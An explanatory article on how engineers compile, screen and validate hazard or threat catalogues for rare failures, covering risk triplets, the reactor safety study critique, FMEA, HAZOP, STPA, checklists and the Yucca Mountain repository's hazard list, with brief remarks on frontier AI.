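# How threat catalogues are built and validated for rare, poorly understood failures

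## What a threat catalogue is, and why rare failures make it hard to build

A threat catalogue is a list of the ways a system could come to serious harm. Each entry has a status, such as kept or ruled out, and the reasons for it. Engineers draw up the list before the system goes into service, so most of the failures on it have not yet happened. Designers of nuclear plants, aircraft and refineries have long kept such lists under various names. Developers of frontier AI systems, meaning systems built on the most capable general-purpose models of their time, have started to write them too.

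Much of the later safety work depends on the threat catalogue, because testers can only check a design against requirements somebody wrote, and those requirements only cover dangers somebody thought of. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, the step in which engineers check that the finished system meets its safety requirements. They trace every failure to requirements validation, the earlier step in which engineers ask whether those requirements deal with all the hazards. Their most glaring example is the two fatal crashes involving the Boeing 737's MCAS flight-control software, whose designers had not dealt with the hazard of one faulty angle-of-attack sensor.

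### The basic terms

Risk specialists do not share one vocabulary, and the Society for Risk Analysis' *SRA Glossary* (2020) calls a single agreed set of definitions unrealistic after several failed attempts. The example of a refinery furnace is enough to define the main terms. Fuel flows to the furnace through a pipe, and a valve on the pipe has to close if the furnace malfunctions. The example comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's December 2025 essay *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, in which a former ExxonMobil engineer applies the oil industry's methods to AI.

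A *hazard* is a state or event that can lead to harm, whether or not anyone intends it, such as fuel running into a malfunctioning furnace. A *failure mode* is a particular way in which a component or system fails to do what it should, such as the fuel valve not closing. The mode is separate from its cause. A glossary from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives "failure to start" as a typical mode and warns that failure data usually record the mode but not always the cause. A valve may stick because of its manufacturer, its surroundings or poor maintenance, and each cause needs a different remedy.

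Security specialists use *threat* narrowly, to mean something a person does deliberately, such as jamming a valve. A threat catalogue covers both accidents and attacks. A *candidate* is a proposed entry that nobody has yet kept or ruled out. *Screening* means ruling out candidates by stated criteria. If a refinery meeting produced the candidates "a reactor explodes" and "a meteor strikes the plant", the engineer in MIRI's essay would keep the explosion as a credible scenario and drop the meteor. *Validation* means checking the catalogue against evidence that its compilers did not use, such as accident reports from other refineries that they had not seen. If one of those reports describes a furnace fire that started in a way missing from the catalogue, the catalogue has failed the check.

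### Risk as a set of triplets

Most of the engineering literature on such lists rests on a definition by two consultants who worked on nuclear risk. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, break the question "What is the risk?" into three: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen. Each answer is a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of them:

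R = {(s_i, p_i, x_i)}, i = 1, 2, ..., N

Here s_i describes a scenario, p_i is its probability and x_i measures the damage. They define a hazard as the same set without the probabilities, {(s_i, x_i)}. The ocean is a hazard in any vessel, but the risk of crossing it is large in a rowboat and small in an ocean liner. A threat catalogue starts as a list of hazards in this sense, and its builders add probabilities later, if at all.

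Two features of the definition matter for rare failures. First, it keeps probability and damage separate. Multiplying them would make a one-in-ten chance of a single death equal to a 1-in-100,000 chance of 10,000 deaths, since both average a tenth of a death. Kaplan and Garrick reject that equation and instead rank the scenarios by damage, add up the probabilities from the worst one down, and take the resulting curve as the risk. Second, each s_i is a category of events. "Pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, so a short list can cover many events, but a badly drawn category can hide an event that needed its own entry.

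The obvious difficulty is that N is finite. Kaplan and Garrick were answering critics of the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), the 1975 attempt to calculate the probability and consequences of a major accident at a US nuclear plant. The critics argued that possible scenarios are infinite, so any list must leave some out, and they were worried about the omissions. Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point and added one more category, s_(N+1), for every scenario not otherwise on the list. This makes the set logically complete and lets analysts treat unforeseen scenarios as a single category whose probability must be estimated. Some AI developers now also separate listed scenarios from unlisted ones, in their own way. TU Delft's current textbook, *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, teaches the device and describes it as often used.

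They also argued that incompleteness cannot count against nuclear reactors in particular, because a risk analysis of any alternative would have the same gap. This is only partly right, because the gap may differ in size between a technology with a century of operation and one with a few hundred plant-years.

### Why failure statistics run out

Engineers usually estimate a failure rate by dividing the number of failures by the operating time. If a turbine has tripped 12 times in 40 years, the estimate is 0.3 trips a year. For an event that has never happened, the same calculation gives a rate of zero, even though the event could still happen.

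In their NRC-commissioned review of the Reactor Safety Study, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) noted that no commercial reactor core had ever melted, and that this gave at best an upper bound on the probability. A short calculation shows how loose this bound is. If core melts occur at an average rate of φ per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in T reactor-years is e^(−φT). The review put experience with the largest commercial reactors at about 300 reactor-years. At a rate of one melt in 100 reactor-years, the chance of no melts over that time would be 5%, so the record is evidence against rates that high. At one in 10,000 the chance is 97%, and at one in a million it is 99.97%. The record is therefore almost no help in choosing between the last two rates, although one is a hundred times the other.

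When data on a rare event are lacking, analysts break it into more common events and combine their probabilities. There are no statistics on core melts, for example, so analysts use statistics on pumps, valves and power supplies. They have to assume whether the parts fail independently, and these assumptions can determine the result. The Reactor Safety Study needed the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which shut the reactor down, would all fail. A single rod failed with a probability of about 10^−4. If the rods fail independently, the probability that all three fail is 10^−12; if one rod failure in a hundred causes the other two to fail, it is 10^−6. The study team took the geometric mean of the two, 10^−9. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that an equally defensible choice of probability distribution would have given about 10^−6, and wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure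 "boggles the mind". They would have preferred the study to state bounds instead of a single number.

Expert judgment helps where the experts have had feedback. Lewis and colleagues compared it to racetrack odds, which match the results well over the long run because the people who set them have watched many races. They warned of major errors where there is no experience at all, such as with the failure of a nuclear pressure vessel. Even where records exist, they can make equipment look more reliable than it is. A valve that staff use only in emergencies may stick open long before anybody notices, which the engineer in MIRI's essay calls a hidden failure.

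Evidence is just as scarce for the category of unlisted scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick proposed estimating its frequency with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a prior probability on new evidence, and the evidence is that no such scenario has occurred at any plant. With a clean record the rule multiplies the prior by e^(−φT), so for small rates the result stays close to the prior. The record also stays clean however many surprises occur, because engineers write a new entry after each one and the residual category's count returns to zero. The number of entries added after accidents would be better evidence, and statisticians have other methods for estimating how many are still missing. Kaplan and Garrick's method also yields only a frequency, and the triplet is incomplete without a value for the damage x_(N+1).

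The extra category has a more modest benefit: the analyst must write down a figure for the unlisted part, which others can then dispute.

### Three kinds of ignorance

"We do not know the risk" can mean three different things, and each calls for different work.

Engineers may know that a failure can happen and how, but not how often. This is true of a valve of a familiar type that has never had to close in an emergency. NUREG-1855, the NRC's guidance on uncertainty in risk assessment, calls this parameter uncertainty. Analysts express it as a probability distribution over the failure rate and carry that distribution through the calculation. More data will narrow the distribution.

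Engineers may also know that a failure can happen but not understand its mechanism. The NRC's guidance gives the example of the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps, whose behaviour after a loss of cooling is uncertain enough that analysts disagree on how to model it. Another example is equipment that may or may not keep working after its room loses cooling. Counting more past failures does little to help, because until the mechanism is clear nobody can say which ones belong in the count. Someone has to run an experiment or build a better physical model.

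Analysts cannot estimate a rate or study a mechanism for failures that nobody has thought of. The NRC classes these failures as completeness uncertainty, along with known omissions such as the effects of ageing or of how a plant's staff are organised. A known omission can be listed in the catalogue as unanalysed, and an analyst can often show by a deliberately pessimistic calculation that it would add little to the estimated risk. Analysts cannot do this calculation for unknown omissions, so the NRC's guidance relies on safety margins, which protect against some failures that nobody has identified.

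Frontier AI systems combine all three. MIRI's essay observes that there is no historical record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. Developers lack strong knowledge of how a learned model operates in a given instance, so the mechanism is obscure. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the developer of a general-purpose model can hardly carry out a hazard analysis at all, because the model is used in a wide range of applications and the hazards lie in surroundings the developer does not know.

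### The objection from completeness, and the reply

Lewis and colleagues gave the standard version of the objection. They wrote that it is "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when building the diagrams from which an analyst derives accident sequences, so any result is open to revision and doubt. In their view, the analyst should instead show with reasonable assurance that the omissions contribute little to the overall risk. They counted an omission as significant if it changes that risk by a factor of two or more.

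The group could not agree on whether the Reactor Safety Study had met that standard. Since its publication, nobody had found a new accident sequence large enough to double the estimated risk. Several hundred reactor-years of operation might also have begun to produce lesser incidents that pointed to unlisted accidents, but the group recognised none, except possibly the fire at the Browns Ferry plant. Some members inferred that unlisted sequences would raise the risk by a small factor at most. Others had "a nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up, and one, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence for a system as complex as a nuclear plant. The evidence only weakly supports the first view, because three years is a short time to wait for rare events. The group was also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human action contributed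 as little to the risk as the study claimed. The study had considered these dangers but played them down, so a longer list would not have fixed the problem.

Even if a catalogue cannot be complete, it can still be traceable, testable and revisable. It is traceable if an outsider can follow each entry back to its source and each exclusion to its reason. The Reactor Safety Study was hard to trace. Lewis and colleagues called it inscrutable and found its calculations very hard to follow, which had hampered the peer review on which its credibility depended. In January 1979 the NRC accepted that the peer review had been inadequate and withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary (NRC, 1979). A catalogue is testable if some observation could show it to be wrong, such as an accident or near miss that it does not list. It is revisable if somebody has the duty to change it when that happens.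 The NRC's guidance on completeness therefore includes a programme of monitoring, feedback and corrective action.

None of this guarantees that the list contains the failure that matters. Revising the list after an unexpected failure also works only if the system's owners survive the failure and can learn from it, which is reasonable to assume for a leaking valve but not for a catastrophe. For the worst events, revisions have to be based on precursors and near misses, or on a deliberate search for missing failures.

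### The stages a catalogue passes through

Building a threat catalogue takes five stages. The compilers first gather candidates from as many sources as they can, because a foolish entry does less harm at this stage than a missing one. They then screen the candidates by stated criteria and record why they dropped each one that failed. They rank the rest so that money and attention go to the worst threats, often using little more than rough orders of magnitude. Next, the compilers, or preferably people who did not help compile the list, test it against evidence that was not used to build it. Finally, they revise the list and return to the first stage, because a change to the system can create new hazards. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers worried about a fire in an aircraft's electronics bay add a fire suppression system, and then have to ask what happens when it fails.

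## Compiling the candidates

Engineers' methods for drawing up the first, unscreened list differ mainly in where the analyst starts. The analyst can begin with the equipment, the purpose of each pipe and vessel, the harm, or the commands that keep the system under control. A chemical reactor that overheated in the early years of computer control is simple enough to illustrate all of these methods.

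The safety engineer Trevor Kletz described an accident at a computer-controlled reactor in an October 1981 newsletter for chemical plant staff, IChemE's *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations*. For each batch, the computer added a catalyst to start a heat-producing reaction, then increased the flow of cooling water to a condenser. If any fault occurred, the program sounded an alarm and left every control as it was. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, just after it had added the catalyst and begun to increase the water flow. The program therefore held the flow at a low value. The operators investigated and found that the oil level was normal, but by then the reactor had overheated, the relief valve had opened and the contents had escaped into the atmosphere.

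A catalogue entry roughly like "a fault signal from unrelated equipment holds the cooling water flow constant just after catalyst is added" would have warned the designers. A fair test of a method is whether it would have led anyone to write that entry, though the test is easier to pass with hindsight.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upward from the components. Analysts list every component and the ways it could fail, then trace each failure's effect on the rest of the system. Hospitals use the same method for medical procedures. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, a study of that use, gives the usual steps. A team from several disciplines picks a high-risk process, draws it as a flowchart, identifies the possible failures with their causes and effects, and scores each failure.

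For the reactor, the components would include the water pump, the valves, the temperature sensors, the computer and the sensor that measures the oil in the gearbox. The team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for its severity (S), for how often it is likely to occur (O), and for how hard it is to detect before it does harm (D). The product is the risk priority number:

RPN = S × O × D

The number lies between 1 and 1,000, and teams usually deal with the highest ones first. Two rows of the worksheet might look like this, with invented scores:

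| Component | Failure mode | Effect | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-water valve | Sticks almost closed | Reactor overheats and releases toxic contents | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100 |
| Gearbox oil sensor | Gives a false low reading | Alarm sounds, operators check the gearbox | 3 | 8 | 5 | 120 |

By this calculation, the false oil reading deserves attention before a stuck valve that could poison people. But the scores are ordinal, meaning they rank failures without measuring the distances between them. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. Multiplying the scores is valid only if they measure those distances, so Quality Digest, a trade magazine, calls the calculation invalid.

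The ranking depends on how the severity levels are numbered. If the team had numbered its ten levels 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100, instead of 1 to 10, the failures would stay in the same order of severity and the team would have learned nothing new about the plant. But the valve would score 100 × 2 × 5 = 1,000 and the sensor 9 × 8 × 5 = 360, which reverses their ranking. The original product can take only 120 different values, and they are unevenly spaced. The highest is 1,000 and the next are 900, 810 and 800, so a difference of 100 points at the top may come from a single step on one scale.

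According to the podcast Quality during Design, the car industry's latest standard has analysts look up an action priority in a matrix of the three scores instead of multiplying them. The scores are still matters of opinion. Because they sit in the same worksheet as the failures, somebody compiling a catalogue may overlook a failure with a low product before anybody has examined it.

FMEA is good at covering equipment thoroughly. Kletz mentions a microprocessor that should have switched off all its output signals if the power failed for more than 20 seconds, but instead opened all the valves and restarted all the pumps. Analysts who go through the plant part by part have a reason to ask how that unit behaves when it loses power. They would also reach the oil sensor, which someone thinking about an overheated reactor might never connect with the problem.

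They would probably have got its effect wrong, though, because an FMEA normally takes one failure at a time, and the false reading was dangerous only in the short period when the batch needed more cooling. The rule in the program would have no row, because it was not a failure of any component. Hardware faults are also not the main problem in control systems. ARIA (2015), the French government's database of industrial accidents, cites reliability records from ten international oil groups for 1981 to 2009, in which the hardware that processes signals in automated systems accounted for only 8% of failures. A team that relied on FMEA alone could write pages about this hardware and little about the program or the people using it.

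### Hazard and operability studies

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from what the designers intended. The team divides the plant into short sections, or nodes, such as the water line to the condenser, and states the intention for each. Here the intention is to increase the flow of water after catalyst enters the reactor. The team then combines this intention with a fixed set of guide words. Each combination gives a deviation, and the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, and whether the existing safeguards are enough. Part of the result for the water line might be:

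| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No water flows | The pump stops | The reactor overheats |
| Less | The flow stays low | The computer holds the valve where it is | The reactor overheats |
| More | Too much water flows | The valve opens too far | The reaction slows and unreacted chemicals build up |
| Reverse | Water drains back out of the condenser | Supply pressure falls | Cooling stops although the valve is open |
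| As well as | Water carries dirt | A filter is missing | The condenser gradually clogs |
| Late | The flow rises after the heat does | The computer responds slowly | The reactor overheats for a time |

The guide words make the team consider deviations that look harmless. For example, extra cooling can leave chemicals unreacted, and they may all react together once the reactor warms up again. An analyst filling in an FMEA could easily write "product delayed" beside a cooling valve that opens too far, without considering the later reaction.

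"As well as" helps a team ask what else a pipe or vessel might contain. Kletz's newsletter also describes an explosion in a drainage pit. Its designers intended the pit to collect only water, so they did not provide nitrogen blanketing, a layer of inert gas that keeps air away from flammable vapour. Some oil inevitably came in with the water, and a fault in the pump ignited it. A team that had asked what might enter the pit as well as water would have had a good chance of listing oil.

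The reactor's owners had carried out a study of this kind, but it did not prevent the accident. The guide word "less" points to low cooling flow, but the participants did not understand what went on inside the computer. They treated it as a "black box" that does what people want without their needing to know how. Kletz recommended asking exactly what the computer would do for every deviation, including a loss of power or of an input or output signal. He wanted engineers to consider each fault separately in each operating mode, because the right action at start-up may be wrong later in a batch. Engineers and researchers have since proposed versions of HAZOP for computer-controlled plants, known as Chazop, which the book *Computer Control and Human Error* surveys.

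Skilled teams still miss hazards. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes a HAZOP of a fertilizer plant in which an experienced team produced 436 actions but overlooked the need to shut a gas supply valve when another unit tripped. This omission contributed to a hydrogen fire.

The method also needs sections with clear intentions, which is one reason *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) chose not to use it for AI systems.

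### Master logic diagrams

A master logic diagram works downward from the harm. The analyst writes the unwanted outcome at the top, divides it into the ways it could come about, and divides each of those again. The process stops at initiating events, the events that could start an accident. The result resembles a fault tree, in which analysts combine failures with "and" and "or" to calculate a probability. Its purpose is more limited, since the analyst only wants to find the starting events and group them. Part of a diagram for the reactor might run as follows:

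- Toxic chemicals reach people
  - They escape from the reactor
    - The relief valve lifts
      - The reactor overheats
        - The reaction produces too much heat (too much catalyst, a wrong ingredient)
        - The cooling system removes too little heat (low water flow, a clogged condenser)
        - Heat comes from outside (a fire beside the reactor)
      - Gas builds up without overheating (a side reaction, a leak of compressed gas into the vessel)
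      - The valve opens at normal pressure
    - Somebody opens a drain or a sampling point
    - The vessel or a pipe breaks (corrosion, a collision)
  - They escape from somewhere else (the catalyst store, a road tanker, the waste tank)

The diagram's quality depends on its divisions. The best ones follow from physics or logic. For example, a reactor warms up only if the heat produced inside it plus the heat entering it exceeds the heat leaving it, so the three branches under "the reactor overheats" cover every case. A reviewer can check such a division without knowing anything about the pumps. The diagram also includes the fire beside the reactor and the spill from the catalyst store, which a team working through the reactor's own components and pipes could easily leave out.

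Further down, the divisions depend on what the analyst already knows. "Low water flow" is on the diagram, but only somebody who knew how the program responded to faults could have written the oil signal underneath it. Leveson and Stephanopoulos (2014) argue in *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety* that no method that traces chains of events, including HAZOP and fault trees, lets analysts find causes they do not already know. They also criticize fault trees with a box reading "Software Fails". The box gives an engineer nothing to look for, because software in such accidents usually does exactly what its programmers intended.

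### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Leveson and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) offer System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) as an answer. They treat safety as a matter of control. In their view, an accident happens when no person or device keeps the system within its safety limits, whether or not a part has broken. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps, and Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* applies an earlier version of them to a similar reactor.

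The analysts begin with *losses*, outcomes that the people concerned find unacceptable. Thomas lists deaths from toxic exposure and economic loss. From these the analysts derive the *hazards*, here the release of a toxic chemical and the inability to make the product. STPA uses "hazard" more narrowly than most of the literature, for a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. The handbook recommends no more than about seven to ten hazards, none of which should mention a component. An analyst who writes "valve failure" at this stage has already begun to overlook other causes.

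The next step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram that shows who or what sends commands to each part of the system and what information comes back. For the reactor, the operator tells the computer to start or stop the process. The computer opens and closes the water and catalyst valves, and both the computer and the operator receive information about the state of the plant.

The analysts then take each command in turn and look for *unsafe control actions*, meaning commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. There are four types, and Thomas has examples of each:

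- *A missing command.* The computer does not open the water valve when the catalyst valve is open.
- *A command that causes a hazard.* The computer opens the catalyst valve when the water valve is not open.
- *A command at the wrong time or in the wrong order.* The computer closes the water valve before the catalyst valve closes.
- *A command that stops too soon or lasts too long.* The computer stops opening the water valve too soon when the catalyst valve is open.

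With four commands and four types, Thomas's table has 16 cells, and he finds an unsafe action for ten of them. Reversing each entry gives a requirement for the designers. For instance, a missing command to open the water valve becomes a rule that the computer must open it whenever the catalyst valve is open.

Finally, the analysts write *loss scenarios*, which explain how the hazard could come about. Some explain why a controller would give an unsafe command. The controller might have broken down, its program might be wrong, another controller might have sent it an unsafe command, or its information about the plant might be false. Others explain why a safe command might have no effect, for example because the valve sticks. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) describes a newer version of this step, which sorts the scenarios into four classes according to where in the control loop the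 behaviour becomes unsafe. The analysts write general scenarios in each class before going into detail.

Analysts can find the missing entry about the oil signal at this stage. An analyst who asks why the computer might stop opening the water valve too soon has to read the program's instructions, and one of them is to leave everything as it is when a fault signal arrives. Leveson and Stephanopoulos use the accident to show that a system can become dangerous without any component failing. This overstates the case a little, since Kletz reported that the oil signal was false, so something in the instruments had gone wrong. Their argument still holds, because a true signal would also have made the computer leave the water valve where it was.

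STPA also covers operators, since a person who gives commands is a controller. One unsafe action would be not stopping the process while the cooling flow is too low. A likely scenario is that the alarm concerns a gearbox, so the operator goes to look at it. Kletz describes a similar case at another plant, where a computer printed a long list of alarms after a power failure. Neither the printer nor the operator would have looked like a failed component, but the operator watched the list print and wondered what to do, when the designers had assumed he would shut the plant down at once.

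Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action provably complete. This claim is about the classification, and analysts can still miss contexts in which a command is unsafe. For example, the entries in Thomas's table concern the time when the catalyst valve is open, but in Kletz's account the catalyst had already gone in, and the valve may have closed again. A designer who took the table literally could protect the cooling water only until the valve closed.

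An example in the handbook has the same difficulty. A rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the devices disabled them, and the cars blocked the ferry system until tow trucks arrived. No component had failed, so an FMEA of the device would probably have missed the problem. An STPA would have found it only if somebody had thought of a car being carried on a ferry.

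The control structure also leaves out some physical dangers. According to the handbook, it does not usually show how close components are to each other or how a fire might spread. The fire beside the reactor is easy to find on a master logic diagram but has no obvious place in a drawing of commands and feedback.

The handbook reports that STPA found everything the older methods found, and more, in every comparison its authors knew of. They developed and teach the method, so this needs independent confirmation. Leveson's 2026 article is more cautious. It describes most published comparisons with HAZOP as weak, partly because the STPA teams were often inexperienced, and says that scientific evaluation in the process industry is only beginning. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts with the same sources to draw different control structures and identify different hazards, so a second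 team may add more to a catalogue than the first team would by going over its work again.

### Inherited checklists and accident records

Most teams also have a list from an earlier project. They keep the entries that apply to the new system and add any new ones. This is quick, and it brings in failures that the team might never have worked out for itself, because they have already happened to someone else. Kletz used his newsletter in this way. After the explosion in the drainage pit, he told readers to check that their flare stacks, vent stacks and sumps had nitrogen blanketing, and that somebody was measuring the oxygen in them.

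Whoever turns an accident report into a checklist entry has to decide how general the entry should be. Kletz compared investigation to peeling an onion, using a small fire as his example. Workers were burning seized bolts off a pump when a spark set fire to a drain about a metre away, which they had covered with a polythene sheet. The obvious entry, "spark ignites a badly covered drain", would help only someone with a similar drain.

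Asking further questions produces more useful entries. The workers had tested the drain for gas and found none, possibly because there was too little air under the sheet for the detector to work. The entry "Gas detector reads zero where vapour has displaced the air" applies to any plant with such detectors. The written instructions also called for flameproof sheets, but over the years everybody had changed to polythene, which was cheaper. "Staff replace a specified material with a cheaper one and managers do not object" applies almost anywhere. These entries are harder to test than the one about the drain, but they are more likely to match a future accident.

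Organisations also forget past incidents. Kletz had collected serious ones that recurred after ten years or more, when the staff had changed and nobody remembered the first occurrence. Written specifications are one protection against this. Another item in the same newsletter describes how six engineers revised the specifications of the company's petrochemicals division in 1980. They had to include the latest experience, but also make the text "instructional rather than discussive" and cut out alternatives. Shorter rules are easier to follow, but if the reason for a rule is left out, later engineers have no way to tell when it has stopped applying.

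The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, shows what can happen when the reason for ruling out a threat goes out of date. According to Leveson, staff were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst and were warming it with ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid. They thought a runaway reaction was impossible because everybody believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once supported this belief, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst, gas built up faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded.

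The changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell installations, though special conditions there had prevented an explosion. Leveson could not establish whether the information never entered Shell's safety records, whether the Moerdijk designers did not look, or whether they looked and thought it irrelevant to their plant. The belief that the catalyst was inert would have weakened any of the four methods. A HAZOP team can apply every guide word to the heating step and still write "no consequence" beside "more temperature" if it believes the catalyst is inert. An analyst using a master logic diagram would have crossed out the branch for side reactions.

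New technology has the opposite problem, because it has hardly any record to inherit. In 1981 Kletz could refer his readers to more than a dozen earlier newsletter items on fires and explosions in stacks and sumps. He had only a handful of incidents involving computers, and asked readers to send him more. A checklist compiled that year would have had many entries on flare stacks and few on software, regardless of how dangerous each was. An inherited list is therefore most reliable where the new system resembles the old one, and its length is a poor guide to how well it covers the parts that are new.

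Leveson recommends writing down the assumptions behind a hazard analysis and watching for changes that would make them false. At Moerdijk, that would have meant checking for changes in the catalyst. In a catalogue, the entry might read "catalyst does not react with ethylbenzene, according to tests on this composition; repeat the tests if the composition changes". A team can also make its own list before consulting the old one, because a team that starts with the old list is likely to let the existing headings guide its search.

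## A complete case: the hazard list for a nuclear waste repository

Yucca Mountain is a ridge of volcanic rock in the Nevada desert, about 160 km northwest of Las Vegas. For three decades the US Department of Energy (DOE) and its contractors studied it as a place to bury spent nuclear fuel and other highly radioactive waste. To get a licence, DOE had to show that the radiation dose to people living nearby would stay within set limits for at least 10,000 years. No country had operated a repository for such waste, so the project had no accident reports to learn from.

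The Yucca Mountain project's hazard catalogue went through every stage from first list to final decision, and its compilers recorded their reasons and counts. *Hazards and scenarios examined for the Yucca Mountain disposal system* (Rechard, Freeze and Perry, 2014) gives the fullest history. Rechard, Freeze and Perry worked at two national laboratories that took part in the project, so this is an insiders' account.

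Waste specialists call the entries on such a list features, events and processes, or FEPs. A *feature* is an object or condition, such as fractures in the rock. An *event* is short compared with the period under study, such as an earthquake. A *process* lasts for much of that period, such as the slow seepage of water. The list needs all three because a repository can fail without anything sudden happening. For example, a container can corrode, letting in water that then carries radioactive material to somebody's well. Only entries that pass the screening go into the performance assessment, a computer model that estimates the dose people would receive.

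### From 1,261 entries to 374

The project started from a draft database of FEPs that the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency was compiling from waste programmes in Canada, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The draft held 1,261 entries, including 281 from Canada and 79 from the United Kingdom. The difference probably reflects how finely each country divided its hazards more than how many it faced.

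These lists mostly described other kinds of rock and other designs, so the Yucca Mountain team added entries of its own. The counts from Rechard and colleagues run as follows:

| Stage | Entries |
|---|---|
| Draft international database | 1,261 |
| After adding 91 from the 1988 plan for studying the site and 201 from other project reports | 1,553 |
| After adding 82 from workshops, 13 from specialists writing reports and 8 from the NRC's review | 1,656 |
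| After grouping, for the 2000 assessment | 328 |
| After reclassification, January 2003 | 359 |
| After further reviews, 2005 | 375 |
| Licence application, 2008 | 374 (152 kept, 222 excluded) |

Before any screening, the team reduced the 1,656 entries to 328 by grouping those that overlapped. It kept the duplicates, filing 1,368 "secondary" entries under the 328 "primary" ones to be screened. The total is now 1,696, 40 more than before, because the team also turned 40 headings into entries. Since nothing was deleted, a reviewer could take an item from the Swedish list and find out where it had gone.

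Later changes in the count are also a poor guide to changes in coverage. The rise to 359 came mostly from splitting entries that the team had partly kept and partly excluded. The last entry removed covered magma breaking through the bulkheads between the disposal tunnels, which engineers had dropped from the design.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Features, Events, and Processes for the Total System Performance Assessment* (2008) describes how the team checked its hazard list for omissions. The team worked from existing lists, brainstormed with specialists, and compared its list with newer ones from abroad. It also compiled a second list independently, by dividing the repository's functions into smaller and smaller parts, and compared the two. It then drew a grid of 14 parts of the repository against 12 kinds of process or event. Each of the 168 boxes covered one combination, such as the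 possible effects of microbes on a container. The team had to explain any empty box, for instance by stating that the combination was not credible.

The grid is a good check on consistency, but it can only reveal gaps under the headings somebody chose. The 2005 version had no column for early failure, in which a defect causes a container or other barrier to fail ahead of time. The team added one for 2008. Comparison with foreign lists also gives less assurance than it seems to, because the project's list came from the same programmes. Rechard and colleagues report that new candidates from later reviews were usually already on the list. This is encouraging, but people with similar training may overlook the same things.

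The team kept the entries in an electronic database. *Yucca Mountain Feature, Event, and Process (FEP) Analysis*, a paper from the project, says the database helped staff and reviewers find each entry and the related parts of the model. The team also kept a separate log of every proposed change to the list and the reason for accepting or rejecting it. Sandia made it a condition of the work that a list "must always be open to new FEPs".

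### The grounds for exclusion

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the radiation standards for the site, and the NRC wrote matching licensing rules. Under these rules the project could exclude an entry if it was inconsistent with the regulations, had a low probability or had low consequences.

The regulations required DOE to assume that society, technology and human biology would stay as they were when it applied for the licence. The NRC thought that forecasts of economic growth and human behaviour would make a licensing decision too speculative. A companion volume to Sandia's report, *Features, Events, and Processes for the Total System Performance Assessment: Analyses* (2008), uses this rule to exclude damage to the ozone layer because it would result from future human activity, even though it might alter the climate and groundwater flow.

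An exclusion by regulation says nothing about how likely the event is. In 1991 the project calculated the chance that somebody drilling for minerals would hit a waste package by accident. The drilling rate in the EPA's standard implied about 17 boreholes over the repository in 10,000 years, each with a 0.75% chance of a hit:

P = 1 − e^(−17 × 0.0075) ≈ 0.12

Later rules removed this 12% event from the main dose calculation and required DOE to analyze a single prescribed borehole separately, without estimating its probability. The rules excluded deliberate drilling because the EPA reasoned that such intruders would know the risks and choose to take them. That reasoning does not cover people downstream who had no part in the choice.

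An entry could be excluded for low probability if it had less than one chance in 10,000 of occurring over 10,000 years, or roughly 10^−8 a year. Some entries, such as a tsunami in the interior of North America, needed no calculation. The team used the frequency of past impacts to show that the probability of a massive meteor strike was below the limit. Where experts disagreed about a probability, the team compared the mean of their estimates with the limit.

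In its 2000 assessment, the project excluded earthquake damage to the containers because it found that shaking at the median estimate of ground motion would not damage an intact one. After comments on that assessment, it switched to the mean, which a few very high estimates can pull upwards. At a frequency of 10^−8 a year, the mean curve gave a peak ground velocity of 10.7 metres a second. The project capped this at 4 metres a second, partly because precariously balanced rocks on the mountain had stayed upright for at least 10,000 years. Even with the cap, it could no longer exclude earthquake damage.

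An entry had low consequence if leaving it out would not significantly change the size or timing of the dose. For example, radioactive material in irrigation water may build up in the soil, wash back down to the groundwater and come up again through the well. In the companion volume, the estimated increase in the average dose from this process is less than 11%, which is considered insignificant compared with the model's other uncertainties. The project could also exclude entries that would only make the repository safer, since leaving them out would make the estimated dose too high.

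The team believed that some events were extremely unlikely but could not calculate their probability well enough to prove it. It excluded them for low consequence instead, using an argument that took their unlikelihood into account. A later reader therefore cannot assume that an event marked "low consequence" would be harmless.

An exclusion may also hold for one question and fail for another. The repository had titanium drip shields to keep water off the containers. The project excluded the possibility that rock falling in an earthquake would tear these shields, because the tears would add little to the radiation dose. But a torn shield also lets water reach a container, and water is one of the conditions for a nuclear chain reaction. According to the companion volume, the exclusion does not carry over to the question of whether such a reaction could occur. Anyone who reuses a catalogue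 therefore has to check which question each exclusion was made for.

The team applied the limits to each entry separately, which does not show how much the 222 excluded entries matter together. Power-plant analysts have the same problem.

### Two forms of the same limit

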